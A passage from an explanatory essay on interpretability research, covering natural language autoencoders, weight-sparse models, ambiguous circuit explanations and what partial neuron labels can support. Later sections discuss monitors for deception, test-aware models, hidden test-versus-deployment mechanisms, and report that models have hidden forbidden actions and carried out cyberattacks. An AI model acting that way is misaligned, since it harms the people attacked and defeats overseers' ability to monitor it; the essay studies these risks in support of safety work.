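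This evidence is stronger than the evidence for most neuron labels, because it covers both what a part does and what happens without it. But it comes from simple tasks in specially trained models. To connect such models with ordinary ones, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense model, with linear maps called "bridges" that convert one model's activations into the other's.

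The approach may work even for single weights. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examined a sparse model that writes code, a pair of sparse and dense models trained on simple stories, and, for comparison, Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model. A substantial share of the non-zero weights in the sparse models could be explained individually, far more than in the dense models. In a dense model, one weight can take part in many circuits and do something different in each.

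Ordinary neurons may also be more useful than their labels suggest. Huang and colleagues could identify the neurons that mattered for an answer from the neurons' responses, but not from their labels. In one of the networks that Saha and colleagues studied, groups of units separated two tasks without any rotation. So researchers can sometimes use neurons to find which parts of a network matter for a task, even if most of the neurons have no good label. Neither experiment compared neurons with the items of a sparse autoencoder, so neither shows which are better to use.

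### Turning a whole pattern into text

The newest methods don't divide up the layer at all. A natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced at Anthropic, turns a layer's whole activation pattern for one token into a few short passages of English. It consists of two language models. The "verbalizer" receives the activations h and writes a text z. The "reconstructor" reads only the text and tries to rebuild the activations. Training rewards the pair for making this error small:

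‖h − AR(z)‖²

AR(z) is the reconstructor's output. Before this stage, both models learn from another model's summaries of the source texts, because otherwise the verbalizer produces nonsense. For three Claude models, the reconstructor recovers 60–80% of the variation in the activations from the finished texts.

The verbalizer's texts can contain things that nobody would have thought to probe for. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The texts referred to a Russian-speaking user well before the model wrote any Russian, even when nothing in the prompt suggested one. This led the researchers to faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in its original language.

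In another case, Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". The text for the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the text, changed related words to match, and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They then added the difference between the two results to the model's activations. When they added enough of it, "rabbit" disappeared from the rhymes, and the model most often used "mouse" or "house" instead. The change succeeded only about half the time.

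Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether texts about a model's activations contain information that the model has but does not report. They asked Qwen3-8B to work out a blogger's age group, the period of a book, or the native language of someone writing in English, phrasing each question in 32 ways. For almost every phrasing, Qwen answered more accurately from texts about its own activations than from the original document.

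### Useful texts full of false claims

Many of the details in these texts are wrong. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested the four natural language autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models. They give an example in which the source calls a singer Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the verbalizer's text calls him Kristopher Ellis and Tracy Ellzell. A reader who saw only the texts could pick the true continuation of the source from ten options 97–99% of the time, but the source contradicted or did not support 76–93% of the claims in those texts.

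That figure probably overstates the problem, because a correct claim about something the model is planning, such as a rhyme it has not yet written, would count as unsupported when it isn't in the source. Other unsupported claims, such as an invented name, are false, and a reader who can't check the facts can't tell the two kinds apart. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise readers to trust themes more than details, and to give more weight to claims that recur over several tokens.

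More training doesn't necessarily help. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed about the same as reconstruction improved. When Lek and colleagues trained new autoencoders for three open models, unsupported claims and badly written passages became more common. Bazzani and Mossing found that all their measures improved over the first 100 rounds of training. After that, the texts became less informative about a book's period and about how Qwen had solved mathematics problems, even as reconstruction kept improving.

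The reward explains much of this. Dingeto changed single claims in the texts of one released autoencoder and measured whether reconstruction got worse. Only about 2% of specific claims had this effect, though this is a minimum because the test often missed information that was certainly present. Paraphrasing a text did little harm, but hiding its content words ruined the reconstruction. The reconstructor seems to rely on the general subject, so a wrong name barely lowers the verbalizer's reward.

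A text can also add true information without increasing the reward. Lek and colleagues imagine activations that point up, down, left or right with equal probability. A text that narrows this to "left or right" is informative, but the reconstructor has to give one answer, and the average of left and right is zero. If all activations have length 1 and m is the length of the average activation that fits the text, the smallest possible expected error is 2 − 2m. Here m is 0 with or without the text, so the text doesn't increase the reward. They therefore trained a version that rewards texts for narrowing down the possibilities. It kept most of the gain in usefulness, with a smaller increase in unsupported claims.

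A text might even work as a code between the two models. In artificial tasks where Dingeto knew the exact content of every activation, all five ordinary training runs produced false wording that the reconstructor relied on. A separately trained reconstructor could make little use of that wording. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of such a code in Claude, where paraphrasing the texts or translating them into French reduced accuracy only slightly.

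### No part to switch off

Šekrst and Geld (2026) make a more basic objection in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. Successful reconstruction shows that a text contains enough information to pick out an activation pattern, but not that the text describes what the pattern does. Hinton's lists of people have the same limitation. The change from "rabbit" to "mouse" in the couplet partly answers the objection, because it altered the output as predicted. Šekrst and Geld reply that such an experiment shows the activations influence the choice, but leaves open whether they amount to a plan, a belief or merely a tendency towards certain words.

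Bazzani and Mossing tested a question of this kind by having Qwen answer multiple-choice questions in which a mark beside one option was sometimes a misleading hint. The verbalizer's text had to show whether Qwen had given a wrong answer because of the hint. Neither longer training nor any of their improvements to the method raised the score. The activations may contain little information about what Qwen would have done without the hint.

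When a text describes a whole pattern of activations, it's also impossible to trace each statement to the part that led to it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that the verbalizer, as a full language model, could infer things that aren't there. A probe or a sparse autoencoder is much less able to do so, because it does little more than add up weighted activations. The texts also don't describe how a network combines one piece of information with another. If a unit or direction in the family network encodes nationality, an experimenter can fix it at its average and predict which answers will change. A sentence that describes James as a middle-generation Englishman could be completely accurate without identifying which units to change.

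## What can be explained when most units have no label?

Whether four labels for thirty hidden units are enough depends on what someone wants explained. Hinton's nationality label helps to explain why the family network slightly activated the right person's counterpart in the other family, because most of the other person units do not encode nationality. None of his labels explains how the central units combine a person with a relationship. Researchers disagree about whether an explanation needs that much detail, and some think the units are the wrong place to look for one.

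### Naming the parts and their connections

In a 2020 essay, *Zoom In*, Chris Olah and colleagues argued for reading networks part by part. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (Freiesleben, 2023) summarises their view as the claims that single units store separate concepts, that the arithmetic between units works like logical reasoning with those concepts, and that certain tasks require a universal set of them. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example of such an explanation. Some parts of a vision network detect edges, others detect right angles, and a final part uses AND to confirm that there are four right angles, which makes a rectangle.

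This kind of account is attractive because people can test it piece by piece. For example, removing the network's right-angle detectors should stop it from recognising rectangles but not from detecting edges. A complete account would also let people predict the network's response to untried inputs, just as recovering a program's source code lets a programmer work out what it will do with any input.

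Freiesleben, a philosopher, doubts that single units store human concepts. Under his test, a unit represents a concept if it is active for instances of the concept and if removing or changing the unit removes or changes the concept's role in the network's predictions. For example, a unit for addition would be active whenever the network adds, and the network could no longer add without it. Freiesleben concludes that units credited with a concept often respond to it only weakly and do not play its role in the network's predictions.

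Hinton's four labels have evidence only for the first part of this test, because he read them from the weights and did not remove any units. The labels for GPT-2 XL's neurons did badly on the second part, since Huang and colleagues found no task on which changing a single neuron had the effect its label implied. But removing one unit at a time can be too strict a test if weight decay has split a role between two units.

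Freiesleben's doubts are about single units. He thinks networks probably do learn some human concepts, along with some that people don't use. A concept spread over several units can still have a single direction, as nationality did in the Sutro Group's network.

Newer networks may be easier to read unit by unit. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that researchers gave up on neurons too early. Cammarata worked on *Zoom In* and later started OpenAI's project to label neurons automatically. In InceptionV1, an image network and early test case for this kind of research, almost no neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. That rose to 99–100% after changes to the architecture that kept the network's size and training data the same. Preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B suggest that about 90% of neuron "poles" (a neuron's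 positive and negative sides, counted separately) have one main role, another 7% have two related roles, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

Cammarata also has an explanation for many neurons that seem to do unrelated things. One neuron first responded to the letters "iy", later in training also to "diy", and eventually to the phrase "do it yourself", where "i" and "y" are never adjacent. This training history shows how the neuron's roles are connected, though someone who saw only the finished neuron might call it polysemantic.

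These percentages are far higher than the scores of the written labels for GPT-2 XL, but they come from an easier test. A neuron can have one recognisable role even if a sentence describing that role doesn't predict the neuron's activation or its effect on the output. The percentages also depend on how many weak activations the researcher counts, as Cammarata acknowledges.

According to *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), another Goodfire post reports that automatically written explanations predict how neurons behave, and that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised one type of model's prediction error by only 2.9%. This is a good reason to ignore weak activations when explaining typical behaviour, but not when looking for rare behaviour, which hardly affects the average error.

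### Explaining how the network came about

In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) argue that people already understand networks through how they are made. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. After training, the network's knowledge is in millions of weights, and nobody can say how it tells a cat from a dog except by pointing to those weights. Lillicrap and Kording recommend studying the architecture, the learning rule and the error that training reduces, and treating the data as the source of everything else.

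They also suggest they would change their minds if people could use a language for describing trained networks to write a powerful network without training it. The exclusive-or network passes this test because anyone who knows the labels AND and OR can set its weights by hand, but Hinton's four labels aren't enough for anyone to build the family network.

Whether larger networks could ever pass depends on how far their skills can be compressed. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet a player who follows three rules never loses. Go has no known equivalent, and any short list of rules for it leaves out a lot that matters. Lillicrap and Kording expect object recognition to be like Go, because much of it consists of facts that can't be derived from general principles. For example, balloons are made of rubber or foil, and the people holding them are often children or clowns. When Lillicrap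 and Kording wrote, researchers could not readily compress networks for a standard image task below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and even the compressed networks weren't readable.

This approach explains why none of the person units in the family network encodes sex. In the training data, the relationship already determines the sex of the answer. Examining only the units would have revealed the gap but not the reason for it. However, when Hinton ran the same procedure twice, one network got four test answers right and the other got three. The architecture, data and learning rule were the same, so they can't explain the difference.

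A network can also have a compact description when none of its units has a label. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) includes a linear network of 5,000 units whose connections confine its activity to six dimensions, so six numbers describe what all the units are doing. Lillicrap and Kording doubt that anything similar will work for complicated tasks. Temperature and pressure can summarise a gas because its atoms are interchangeable, but each cell in a brain may be different.

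Explaining a network by its training also requires a theory of what training produces. In 1986 Hinton remarked that there was no general theory of how examples should be generalised. Simon, Kunin and colleagues argue that a theory of training is emerging, and compare it to mechanics in physics, in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026). Mathematicians can solve some simplified networks exactly, simple laws relate the performance of large models to their data and computing power, and some training settings carry over from small to large models. But Simon and colleagues concede that people still discover most training methods by trial and error, and that theory plays little part in everyday practice.

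This would fill only part of the gap Hinton described. A theory of training could predict which rule a network will learn, but the word "should" also raises the question of which rule is right. The rule "an uncle is the husband of an aunt" fits Hinton's family trees but not every family. No theory of the network alone can determine which rule the examples were meant to teach.

Simon and colleagues aim to predict overall statistics for typical cases rather than describe every unit. They compare a theory that describes every unit to a map as large as the world. They expect the study of individual mechanisms to continue alongside their statistical approach, as biology does alongside physics.

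### Is a network that nobody can describe a theory?

Psychologists had a more basic objection to networks they could not read. In *Networks and Theories* (1991), McCloskey argued that networks are neither theories of human thought nor simulations of theories, although they may help people develop theories. Suppose the family network matched people's answers about relatives perfectly, including their mistakes. A psychologist could copy its 576 connections and reproduce those answers without being able to say how people work out who someone's aunt is, and would then have to explain the network as well.

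Green, in *Are Connectionist Models Theories of Cognition?*, asks what networks are if they are not theories, and why psychologists should pay attention to them. An earlier answer, from Seidenberg's *Connectionist Models and Cognitive Theory* (1993), is that studying networks can supply a small set of general principles that apply in many domains. Goldsmith (1998) points to Seidenberg's distinction, borrowed from the linguist Noam Chomsky, between "descriptive" theories, which organise the experimental data, and "explanatory" ones. Goldsmith thinks Green was asking for the descriptive kind.

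Hinton set out to show that training can discover useful features that nothing in the input describes. Seidenberg's answer suits that claim, because three readable person units are good evidence for it even if the rest remain unlabelled. McCloskey's objection would apply if Hinton had claimed that people represent their relatives as this network does. But even on Seidenberg's answer, someone still has to show that a network's behaviour follows from the general principles and not from an incidental choice, such as having six person units. That takes either an analysis of the network or experiments with many variants of it.

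### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Even a network small enough to examine completely may have more than one explanation. Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute exclusive-or, then used two methods to list the explanations that fitted it.

In one search, researchers listed every part of the network that connects the inputs to the output, and ran each part by itself. They found 85 of these parts, called circuits, that gave every answer correctly. For each circuit, they looked for consistent ways, from layer to layer, to read its units as logic gates such as AND or OR. They found about 536 readings per circuit on average, and 45,543 in all.

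In the other search, the researchers started with an algorithm and looked for a place in the network that might carry it out. Several algorithms compute exclusive-or, such as "at least one input is on, and not both" and "the first is on and the second is off, or the reverse". To test a location, they changed the activations there as if one step of the algorithm had given a different result, then checked whether the network's output changed as it would in the algorithm. They tried only two algorithms but found 159 ways of matching them to the network that passed this test perfectly, including some for each algorithm.

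A single unit can have more than one reading because activations are graded while logic gates are on or off. Suppose a unit's activation depends on how many inputs are on:

| Inputs that are on | Activation | "On" means above 0.25 | "On" means above 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Off | Off |
| One | 0.5 | On | Off |
| Both | 1 | On | On |
| Reading | | OR | AND |

Either reading is acceptable if the rest of the circuit has a reading that fits with it. Some of the 45,543 readings may therefore come from forcing yes-or-no labels onto units like this one, which counts the inputs that are on. In the totals, the same algorithm in two places also counts as two explanations, and circuits can count separately even if they differ by a single connection. The 45,543 readings therefore represent far fewer different ideas about how to compute exclusive-or.

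Still, the problem grew with the size of the network. When the hidden layers went from two units each to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches to an algorithm rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit reading. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates, so networks trained on more tasks may be less ambiguous. But the last few layers of a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones contained 3,209 working circuits.

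These results undermine a claim that a network computes something in a particular way, in particular units, if the only evidence is that the explanation passes a test of this kind. They don't affect predictions on which all the explanations agree. Méloux and colleagues point out that classical mechanics has two formulations, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which describe different underlying entities but make the same predictions, so someone who only wants predictions can use either.

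The choice matters more to someone who wants to change a network. If two separate circuits can each do a task, removing one may leave the behaviour intact. The whole network also may not rely on a circuit that works in isolation. Méloux and colleagues therefore suggest requiring a causal reason for leaving parts of the network out of a circuit. OpenAI's weight-sparse language models met a stricter standard, because removing a circuit also destroyed the ability it was meant to explain.

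An explanation can also fit a network that has learned nothing. In 2009, neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and a standard analysis found "brain activity" related to the people's emotions. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) report in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal tests can similarly produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. They recommend treating each explanation as a statistical estimate and comparing it with explicit alternatives.

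If the 24 weights of one of Hinton's person units are random, the chance that the weights for the English people are all higher or all lower than those for the Italians is 2 in 2,704,156, or about one in 1.35 million. A unit that separates the two groups perfectly after training is therefore very unlikely to do so because of its starting weights.

### What partial labels are good enough for

How much of a network a description has to cover depends on its use:

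| Use | What the description has to get right | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Predict a generalisation | A feature the network uses, and which items share it | Try new questions |
| Find a fault | The feature or training data behind an error | Correct it and see whether the error goes away |
| Build a monitor | Something that changes when the behaviour occurs | Try known cases and ordinary inputs |
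| Rule out a mechanism | Every part, and the ways the parts can combine | No sample of cases is enough |

Hinton's labels work well for the first use. Someone who knows that Victoria and Lucia have very similar patterns can predict that the network will probably name Victoria's brother correctly once it has learned who Lucia's brother is. The prediction doesn't require knowing what every central unit does, and one new question can test it.

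The one wrong test answer from the Sutro Group's network named a woman from the wrong branch of the family, so a search for the fault can begin with how the network represents branch. A wrong lead wastes some time but does little other harm if the investigator checks the result. This may be why texts from natural language autoencoders are useful to investigators even though many of their details are false. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave such texts to AI agents investigating a deliberately misaligned model. These agents found the root cause more effectively than agents with other tools, and did so without seeing the training data responsible.

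That kind of investigation also makes studying a network's insides less separate from studying its training. When an early Claude model answered English prompts in Russian, researchers used text descriptions of its activations to find the faulty training examples responsible.

A monitor needs only a measurement that reliably separates the target behaviour from everything else. The measurement can come from one neuron or a direction across thousands, and the other neurons don't need labels. Its builders need examples of the behaviour to test it on, and they have to keep testing, since Dingeto's probes performed close to chance after 1,500 more steps of training. A monitor that works for known kinds of deception could miss a new kind.

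### Showing that something is absent

Partial labels can't show that a model has no mechanism for behaving well during tests and badly afterwards. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons, so even perfect labels for 97% of them would leave 9,216 unexplained. Those neurons could easily contain a small mechanism that stays inactive until a particular combination of inputs appears. A single unit can detect that two conditions hold together, and a network needs only two hidden units to compute exclusive-or.

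A label for every neuron wouldn't be enough either. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, Winer (2026) argues that checking neurons one at a time would miss deception, because it would lie in how the neurons interact and not in any single neuron. Winer, who works at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), wants to divide a model into simple pieces that can't act together towards a bad outcome.

Testing the model's behaviour also has limits, because it can miss rare failures. If a failure occurs on one input in 100,000, there is about a 90% chance that 10,000 random tests will miss it, but it would happen about 1,000 times over a hundred million uses. Winer similarly cautions that a correlation between two neurons on 100 sampled inputs doesn't show that they are correlated on other inputs. Most neuron labels are based on samples of this kind.

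The exclusive-or experiment also shows that even if a harmless circuit fully accounts for a model's behaviour in tests, there may be a second circuit elsewhere in the model. Someone could at least list the family network's answers to all 288 possible questions, but nobody can do that for a language model.

### What laboratories now work on

Two leading laboratories have moved away from trying to explain whole models. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) describe how their team at Google DeepMind turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving safety problems directly, choosing problems that suit its skills and measuring progress by experiment. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda cites Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised that it was being tested as an influential example. A study like that needs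 a good measure of one property but doesn't require explaining the whole network.

Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change a year later. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team had mainly aimed to understand models fully, by dividing them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. The team now concentrates on work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

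Part of the reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey writes that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's activations directly. Models have also carried out cyberattacks on real systems and tried to hide forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what led to this behavior.

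Partial descriptions can support uses such as monitoring and investigation, so the change of priorities makes sense. But it doesn't bring anyone closer to showing that a dangerous mechanism is absent.

### The case for continuing to seek full accounts

Cammarata argues that complete accounts may take much less effort than researchers thought. Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders and similar tools because neurons seemed too tangled to interpret. If most neurons in current models have one main job, researchers could study the network itself and use large numbers of AI agents to test explanations of its parts. But testingthewaters questions whether this will hold for the leading laboratories' models, whose architectures are not public.

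Winer's reason for continuing even if the work stays difficult is that ARC wants to estimate from a model's weights how often it would behave catastrophically, without first observing an example. The estimate would then guide further training until the expected rate was acceptably low. ARC already has an algorithm that estimates a simple kind of network's average output from its weights more efficiently than running the network on random inputs.

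That result is still far from applying to a language model. The algorithm's accuracy is an average over networks with random weights, whereas training gives weights a structure that the method would have to detect and use. ARC also needs a mathematical definition of good behaviour and ways to handle realistic inputs. But the method's estimates don't depend on people naming the network's parts, so if it worked, it could take account of every unit and still leave most of them without a label.
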